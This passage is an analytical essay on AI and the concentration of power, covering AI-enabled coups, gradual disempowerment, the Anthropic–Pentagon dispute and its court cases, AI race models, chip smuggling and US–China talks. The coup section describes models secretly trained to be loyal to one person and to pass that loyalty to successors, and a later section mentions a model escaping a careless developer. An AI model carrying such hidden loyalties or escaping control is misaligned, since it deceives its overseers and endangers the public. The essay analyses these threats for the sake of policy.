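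Hidden loyalties would be harder to guard against. A company's chief executive, or a spy among its engineers, could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help that person take power. AI already does much of the work of building new AI, so such a model might pass its loyalty on to its successors. An army could then deploy thousands of systems that had passed every test but were secretly loyal to one person, and parliament could not investigate because nobody would have noticed.

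Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A few people with much better AI than everyone else would in effect have a huge staff of experts in weapons, hacking and strategy. Human experts on such a project would eventually question its purpose, and one of them might tell a journalist. That check could be lost if AI did the work instead.

One set of proposals would have developers train models not to help with coups and write similar limits into their contracts with governments. Outsiders would check models for hidden loyalties, and governments would buy AI from several companies. The analysis behind these proposals concerns what could happen, not anything that has happened. Armies still consist overwhelmingly of people, so there is time to adopt these measures.

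### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe a slower route that doesn't require anyone to plot. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people to work, buy things, vote and fight, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over these roles. A company that replaces its staff can spend some of the savings on lobbying for rules that favour more automation, so a loss of people's influence in one area leads to losses in others.

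More than four-fifths of the American government's revenue comes from income and payroll taxes on individuals. If automation destroyed much of that revenue and the government replaced it by taxing a handful of AI companies, officials would have more reason to please those companies and less reason to worry about voters' wages. *Extreme power concentration* compares such governments to oil states, which can fund themselves without relying much on their citizens and often have poor political records.

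Norway is the obvious exception, since it was a stable democracy when it discovered a large oil field in 1969 and has remained one. Democratic institutions can apparently survive oil wealth if they are established before it arrives. But Norwegians kept their jobs, so their government still needed them, whereas a government with enough capable AI might not need its citizens.

For most of history, people have not governed themselves democratically. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that an unusual set of conditions allowed modern democracies to arise and last, and that those conditions may not continue.

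Hadshar also thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar points out that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. A small group with a vast AI workforce might get around them, and elections could continue without deciding much.

A coup has leaders whom prosecutors could charge. But if people lose control gradually, each step could be legal and even popular. The leaders of companies and governments might lose influence too, if those who kept people in charge lost out to competitors. Citizens could still vote out a government, but its replacement would face the same pressures. This seriously limits what accountability can solve, because there may be no particular decision for anyone to answer for.

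### Putting numbers on it

Forethought's newsletter published probability estimates for some of these routes in November 2026. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a version posted on LessWrong, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem.

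The estimate is lower for anyone who doubts either assumption. If superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of being aligned if it does, the scenario nonplus describes has a chance of about 8%. The other 92% includes futures in which the AI systems themselves take over.

The 23% combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The ranges around it are wide, so the difference between 15% and 30% doesn't mean much. The ranking of the routes is more useful, although it is also a matter of judgement. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and routes for company leaders total about 8%. Company leaders face an extra obstacle, because the government they live under would probably notice the threat and is strong enough to block it.

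The two largest routes to unaccountable power are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Amodei's plan to keep democracies ahead is meant to block the first, but it could make the second easier by giving an elected leader the world's best AI and a company to run it.

### A company stronger than its government

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, is more worried about companies. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the observation that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already use it to find security flaws before attackers do, and auditors and armies may eventually depend on it too.

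The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so a customer who distrusts one can use another. That could change if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. By the time the next company reaches the same point, the leader will have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Its AI might then be so much better than any other that the police and the army would have to use it even to defend themselves against it.

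The company could sell AI systems to the government while secretly making them loyal to its own chief executive. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to design weapons that threatened the American military. Cotra thinks either is plausible if progress is fast enough. Several equally strong companies would help, but she points out that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work.

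She is interested in two other remedies:

1. Any model that a company uses internally must also be on sale to everyone else.
2. Companies must train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for the chief executive or anyone else to change this secretly.

The sales rule would stop a company from building up a secret lead, but it conflicts with keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals. In April 2026 it would have forced Anthropic either to sell Claude Mythos to anyone who wanted it or to stop using it internally. A compromise might be to give the government and several rival companies access. The obedience rule is better suited to preventing a coup, though a model that obeys the law offers little protection against a leader who can change the law. Cotra says both rules would need a third party to check that companies comply,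 ideally starting before any company has a decisive lead.

Jake Steckler argued in October 2026 that hard power, the ability to coerce people by force, is difficult to seize. That is a good reply to the most alarming version of Cotra's scenario. A company with brilliant weapon designs would still need factories, materials and time to build the weapons. Satellite images, tax inspections or reports from neighbours might reveal a private arms industry, and the government already has nuclear weapons and over a million soldiers.

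This reply is much weaker when the danger comes from a head of government. A president already commands the armed forces, so he doesn't have to seize them. He only needs to stop them from refusing orders, and he could start by automating the posts where refusal is most likely.

### Two million officials

Alan Rozenshtein, an American law professor, made a related argument in an October 2025 lecture. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations still constrained presidents each time their power grew, and that AI removes those constraints. The title refers to unitary executive theory, which holds that the president should control everyone in the executive branch.

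That theory has always been hard to put into practice because nobody at the top can watch all of the American government's roughly two million civilian employees. A president who spent one minute on each would need almost four years without sleep, nearly a full term. Officials therefore have a good deal of freedom. An AI system could read every memo and report the officials who seemed to be stalling.

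Some of this would make government more democratic. If voters elect a president to carry out a policy, an official who quietly stalls it isn't answering to the voters. Closer supervision could also expose bribery and incompetence. In Bovens's terms, AI would probably make officials more accountable to their superiors.

But the same officials also hold the president to account by testifying to Congress, talking to inspectors and refusing illegal instructions. If AI let a president identify every doubter within a day, he would learn much more about his officials, but Congress would learn less about him. So AI could make nearly everyone in a government, except its leader, more accountable.

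### "All lawful uses"

In 2026 the Trump administration and Anthropic fought over who could set limits on military AI. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses".

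Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on the department's use of Claude but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated.

On February 24, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology,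 and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The department denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared, and its real objection was to a supplier having a veto. According to WFMD, a radio station in Maryland, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two restrictions would have had little effect on its plans.

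Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic is unelected, and its founders can outvote all its other shareholders. A general would be right to worry about a company that could change the terms in the middle of a war.

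On the other hand, a contract that allows every lawful use permits a lot. American agencies can buy data about people's movements from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. That mattered less when analysts could look at only a few people at a time, but an AI system could go through records on millions. Congress could ban this, but until it does, such a contract lets whoever runs the department decide whether to do it.

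Anthropic wrote limits into a government contract, roughly as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had recommended. But it had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it depended on the department's word.

### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled in Anthropic's favour on nearly every claim. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them. Lin also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

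On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under a 2018 law. It voted two to one to let the department exclude Claude from its supply chain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, notes that the majority found "ample support" for the department's decision.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might manipulate a product to stop it working. Anthropic said it had no hidden switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". They also thought the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract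 term rather than for its opinions about AI.

The majority's worry resembles the concern about hidden loyalties in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Whoever trains a model can change what it will do, and the customer may not notice. But having an independent inspector test each new version could have addressed much of that worry without a ban on the supplier.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had other suppliers who had never raised its concerns.

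On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree, since it had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remained in effect in the meantime.

Anthropic's case against the government meets Bovens's definition of accountability because the government had to hand over its reasons, a judge examined them, and she ruled against a president in wartime. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to win such a case against the Communist Party. The dispute also supports the view that a government can still overpower an AI company. Hegseth was able to threaten Anthropic's business within a few days, while the company took six months to win its first final judgment.

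The delay matters because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges didn't want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active conflict. The department had ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days of March 6, a period that ended on September 2, more than three weeks before the court ruled. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, because neither case was about that.

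### The school in Minab

The conflict the judges had in mind was the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

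Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began. For comparison, after American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people, the military published its investigation within seven months and disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges.

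Several parties could be responsible for Minab, and each can blame another. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His ignorance is believable, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't see how the department used its model. It is also troubling that the maker of a system can't find out whether the system helped kill 120 children.

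If Amodei is right that a person approved the strike, Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare wouldn't have prevented it. But approval means less as the pace increases. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people shared the work, but an officer who receives a target from a trusted system, with more waiting, may have little chance of noticing that a map is out of date. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system he barely controls.

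The children's parents have the strongest claim to an explanation but little power to get one. They can't vote in American elections, and American law largely bars lawsuits over combat. Congress can demand the Pentagon's files, and the new Congress may be more willing to do so. Until someone with that authority uses it, nobody outside the military can establish who should answer for Minab, a disaster in which a democracy used AI.

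The AI may not have been the main cause. Armies bombed the wrong buildings long before they had language models, and governments have often been slow to admit it. AI speeds up attacks and increases the number of people who could be blamed for a mistake.

### Citizens with their own AI

The economist Lionel Page argued in October 2026 that AI could also help citizens check their rulers. Governments publish far more than anyone can read, and journalists and opposition parties have small staffs. A local newspaper with a good AI model could compare every contract its city signs with the prices that other cities pay. A family fighting an official decision could get help that used to require a lawyer.

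This makes it easier for outsiders to find out what happened and ask about it, but courts, legislators and voters still determine whether the official faces any consequences. South Korea's legislators knew about martial law because Yoon announced it on television, but they still needed soldiers who wouldn't stop them from voting.

Citizens' AI also can't analyse documents that the government keeps secret, such as the Pentagon's findings on Minab. Rulers can use AI to persuade as well as to govern. *Extreme power concentration* cites a British government study in which AI models were more persuasive in conversation than expert canvassers. If most people got their information from a few models, a president wouldn't need to censor the press to influence what they heard. Page's point therefore applies best where citizens can choose among several models and the government can't pressure the companies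 that make them.

### Democratic and accountable

"Democratic" is a poor substitute for "accountable" in deciding who should control AI. A democracy lets citizens choose their leaders, but the people affected by a particular decision may still be unable to challenge it. In 2026 the American government had to explain to a judge why it had blacklisted Anthropic, but it hadn't publicly explained how it came to bomb a school in Minab. Anthropic had lawyers, a constitutional claim and a court willing to hear it, and the families in Minab had none of these.

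The critics are still right to prefer democracies. A president who loses an election has to leave office, and an American company can sue the government and keep criticising it. But much of that protection depends on the government needing people who can refuse, and AI may reduce that need before anyone notices. A democratic government that automated its army and civil service could keep holding elections yet be much less accountable than it is now.

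This weakens any plan that relies only on democracies having the best AI. The plan would also have to specify which uses are forbidden, who inspects the systems and who can switch them off. A supplier's contract doesn't secure such rules well, because the government can find another supplier. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two limits into law, they would apply to whichever company provided the model, and an officer ordered to break them would have a legal reason to refuse.

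## Whether one unaccountable developer is enough to undo the rest

An American law against mass surveillance or autonomous killing would bind every company that supplies the American government, but not a Chinese developer or a company that had moved to a country with looser laws. The critics' argument works only if a few developers like these could defeat everyone else's precautions. That assumption holds much better for some dangers than for others.

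### Dikes and missiles

In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods by how individual contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that they add up. Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the smallest contribution sets everyone's protection. He called this a weakest-link good. Missile defence is a best-shot good, because if several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves everybody and only the best battery matters.

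Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1796 eventually protected people all over the world, but until 1977 travellers could still carry the virus back into countries that had eliminated it. That year health workers stopped it in Somalia, the last country where it was still spreading.

Defensive AI tools are mostly best-shot goods. A company that finds a flaw in widely used software and publishes the repair protects everyone who installs it, whatever other companies do. The same goes for a new way of making models safe, if its inventor shares it. Preventing catastrophic accidents is closer to a weakest-link good, because a model that escaped from the least careful developer could attack everybody else. Hirshleifer's distinction fits the concentration of power less well, because the outcome depends on whether anyone is strong enough to resist the strongest controller.

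Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least on weakest-link goods, where nobody can make up for their neglect, and most on best-shot goods, which they can leave to someone else. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. So we should expect AI companies to underinvest in defensive tools, each hoping that another will pay for them, but to have a stronger motive to prevent their own accidents.

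A developer that doesn't believe in the danger lacks that motive. The others may then give up on precautions too, because theirs are pointless if one developer takes none. People who say American safety rules are useless unless China has them too are reasoning this way.

### Five developers

Each AI developer adds its own chance of an accident, so the overall risk depends on all of them, not only on the least careful. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If regulators get four of them to cut their risk to 0.2% but can't compel the fifth, which stays at 2%, the overall chance falls to about 2.8%.

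| Yearly risk of each developer | Total per year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 2% | 9.6% | 64% |
| Four at 0.2%, the fifth at 2% | 2.8% | 25% |
| Four at 0.2%, the fifth at 4% | 4.8% | 39% |

Governing four of the five developers removes most of the risk, but the total couldn't fall below 2% even if those four became perfectly safe. In the last row, the fifth developer takes more risk to catch up, which cancels almost a third of the improvement. It would have to raise its own risk to about 8.9% to cancel all of it.

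In this example, one unaccountable developer doesn't undo the rest, but a one-in-four chance of catastrophe over a decade is too high to count as containment. The critics' conclusion therefore holds, but it doesn't justify the fatalism that people sometimes draw from it.

The four developers can also make the fifth safer. If they published a technique that halved the fifth's risk to 1%, the total would fall to 1.8%. The fifth would have a selfish reason to use the technique if it was cheap and didn't slow development much. If the developers' risks have a common cause, such as a flaw in a training method they all use, the original total is lower than 9.6%, and one discovery could help all of them.

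### Trading safety for speed

Whether the fifth developer would go to 4% depends on how competitors respond to one another. In the best-known model of this, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing one.

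Teams also differ in how much they mind losing to a rival, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity in their model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates enmity as a comparison between a rival's victory and a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

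Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the better one leads by L. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the weaker team can win by choosing slightly less than s − L. Winning that way is worth s − L to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is enmity. The weaker team therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than L/e. To avoid this, the leader can choose a safety of at most L/e, or 1 if L/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. If enmity rises to 1, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

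Extra teams raise the risk of disaster because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The table gives the chance of disaster under that assumption.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
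| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know where they stand. A team that doesn't know holds back from cutting safety because the cut might be unnecessary, while a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much to cut. In a third version of their model, where teams know only their own skill, adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take big risks and they become less likely to win.

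Getting developers to disclose more could lead their rivals to race harder. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that a team races harder when it learns that a rival is close, but that learning a rival is far ahead or far behind discourages racing. Disclosure about safety differs from disclosure about capability, though a good inspection may well reveal both.

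The 2016 model also simplifies the race by assuming that teams choose only once, that perfect safety is possible, and that a losing team's AI harms nobody. An unaccountable developer therefore matters only if it wins, whereas in the five-developer example it can cause a catastrophe even if it finishes last. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which a careless developer itself bears the risk of a setback. Developers who ignore safety win short races, but in long ones there is enough time for setbacks to undo their advantage.

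Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that safety knowledge builds up over time, so companies that move more slowly have more of it when they reach each new level of capability. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best speed for the three companies together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. The comparison between policies is more useful than the 75% itself, which Gan borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and which isn't an estimate of the real danger. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would only reduce the 75% to about 54%. Gan therefore expects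 little from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit.

The fifth developer might slow down somewhat if the others did. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals do too, but by less, because they have less reason to fear losing. One company's restraint therefore helps, but much less than a rule for all of them would. Gan adds that the rivals might not slow down under other assumptions about the prize.

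There is a little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, which earned more money but added to the chance of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they weren't. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that after an opponent had played unsafely, the odds that a player would do the same were roughly 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result, which gives the paper its title, was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players also risked only their own winnings,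 so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they are risking everyone else's lives, as an AI developer does.

If both results hold for companies, the fifth developer's behavior depends heavily on how the other four become careful. If the four slow down, the fifth is under less pressure and may stay at 2% or below. If they speed ahead while holding the fifth back, as they would under the plan for democracies to stay in front, the fifth is more likely to gamble.

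### One project or many

Merging all five developers into one project with the same 2% risk would bring the total risk down to 2%, which is better than governing four of them well. But if only the four Western developers merged and the Chinese one stayed outside, two projects at 2% each would give a total of about 4%, which is worse than keeping the four separate and auditing them. To do better than auditing, the Western merger would also need to make the new project safer.

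A merger could also make the remaining race more hostile. A project run by the American government, of the kind Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, would look to Beijing like a weapons programme. In the table above, two teams with full enmity and full information have the same 67% chance of disaster as five teams with half the enmity, so merging five teams into two would not reduce the risk if it also doubled the enmity.

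Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end racing among Western companies but might provoke China to speed up. It would have fewer sites to protect, but its importance would attract more spies. Hadshar and Davidson thought it unclear whether one project would reduce racing or improve security overall. They thought it fairly clear that it would concentrate power, which was their main worry. When there are several companies, they can expose one another's misconduct, customers can leave, and staff can resign and work for a competitor. Hadshar and Davidson therefore tentatively opposed a single project.

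That conclusion depends partly on whether checks inside a project could replace the checks between companies. An international project might do better because governments that distrust one another would each want inspectors and a vote. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a popular model. Another is Intelsat, which the United States and other mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61% of the ownership and later accepted a much smaller share of the votes.

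Neither model helps unless the unaccountable states join, and there is little sign that they or anyone else wants to. Chesterman recalls that when the UN discussed global arrangements for AI at its 2024 summit, there was no support for anything ambitious and no money for it. In Gan's model, the race would also end if every company published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. But real companies publish late and withhold a lot, and open release has its own dangers.

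### Chips that leak

If the fifth developer won't join or obey, others can try to limit what it can build. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The policy relies on a chokepoint, because Nvidia designs nearly all the best chips and TSMC makes them.

Export controls have not kept all restricted AI chips out of China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle figure is more than the 100,000 chips xAI's Colossus data centre opened with the same year, although smuggled chips are harder to assemble into one big cluster. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or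 trying to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the chips involved, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long played down the smuggling. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee under oath, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules. Two days earlier, House members had questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, and a senior House Republican accused him of "willful blindness" (Curi, 2026).

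The Senate Banking Committee is asking about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, on two other weaknesses. Companies in third countries can buy chips and pass them on, and Chinese developers can rent computing power over the internet from data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand without the chips having to enter China.

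The investigation now reaches the government. Huang's defence is that Nvidia didn't know, and Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what it had told the company. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. Mollman and Feldman add that when Huang was briefly out of his job this autumn, Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return, even though the administration is supposed to police Nvidia's exports.

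A trusted server could roughly locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, and so isn't in China. This wouldn't identify a Chinese developer renting the chip from abroad. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on sales and on such rentals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

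Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers but can't make them careful. A company short of computing power has to choose between training a better model and testing the one it has, and in the race models its incentives favor training. A company that depends on smuggled chips also has to hide where it trains its models, which makes any future inspection harder.

### Threats of sabotage

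Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher method in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. It would sabotage the project first, starting with spying and covert damage to training runs and, if necessary, moving on to attacks on power stations or data centres. In their view, if every state expects this, none will rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

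Deterrence is attractive against a totalitarian state because it doesn't require the other side to have courts or elections. But each side must be able to see what the other is doing. A missile launch is hard to miss, but a state may not notice that AI agents in a rival's laboratory have found a much more efficient way to train models. The states would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on what level of AI development would provoke an attack. If that threshold is vague, a state might attack too early or discover the danger too late.

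Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then built up a larger, secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. Careful projects also face the same threat as careless ones. A dictator could sabotage a democracy's well-inspected data centre more easily than a democracy could find the dictator's hidden one, so deterrence may encourage secrecy. Deterrence may help most by giving both governments a reason to negotiate, as nuclear weapons did.

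### When closed states kept their treaties

Arms control has worked better than people who distrust dictators might expect. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each side could keep a team outside one of the other's missile factories. Those inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

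The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret bioweapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Sverdlovsk leak nearly exposed the programme. The same government was preparing to comply with another treaty while it violated this one, so the type of government can't explain why it treated them differently.

Whether one violator can undo an agreement depends largely on how easily others can see the violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a treaty on missile defences forbade one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. Iraq, by contrast, let inspectors into its declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while it worked on a bomb at sites they didn't visit.

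Benefits can also persuade a closed state to accept limits. Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, and inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying. The United States pulled out in 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. A closed state considering an AI treaty would remember that a democracy can also abandon an agreement.

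These cases may make treaties look more powerful than they are, because states mostly sign agreements that they already find acceptable. AI is also harder to inspect than missiles, because its military and civilian uses look alike and it runs throughout the economy. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is most difficult for technologies with both features, because inspectors need so much access to catch cheating that they also learn secrets the inspected state needs to protect.

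Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), worked out how inspectors might manage with less access:

1. Governments keep track of who owns large numbers of advanced chips.
2. The chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, in a form that the owner can't alter.
3. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model.
4. Inspectors pick some snapshots at random and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the record is true.

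If a forbidden training run produced 1% of the snapshots in a data centre, inspectors who checked 300 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The weak point is the ownership register, because a state with a hidden stock of chips could repeat what Iraq did. Smuggling makes such a stock easier to build, and more efficient training methods would reduce the number of chips the state would need.

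Chesterman doubts that states will build strong institutions for AI before a crisis, since the UN was founded after a world war and the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima. He acknowledges that the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer came quickly. A race further reduces the trust that such institutions need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Officials who can't bear to come second might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control.

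### Washington and Beijing

The two governments have at least started to talk. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the two sides then announced a dialogue on AI. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives much the same account, including a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides promised faster work on military crisis communications.

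The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said, before November's summit in Shenzhen, that the dialogue would share methods of testing models and set up a direct line for serious incidents. Sharing tests is a sensible place to begin because it gives a careless developer better tools without requiring anyone to trust that developer. It addresses the best-shot part of the problem, where one developer's best work can help all the others.

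An incident line could matter a great deal if an AI system from one country attacked the other's power grid and the victim had an hour to decide whether it was an act of war. But the line only helps if the other government answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. The line also depends on each government knowing about its own companies' accidents. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it, and a Chinese company might have stronger reasons to keep quiet.

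Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A moment later, he described the promise more narrowly, as a ban on launching any "major military operation" without a human involved. He didn't explain how either side would check that the other was complying, and neither could easily inspect the other's command systems. The promise would also permit a strike like the one on the school in Minab if a person approved it.

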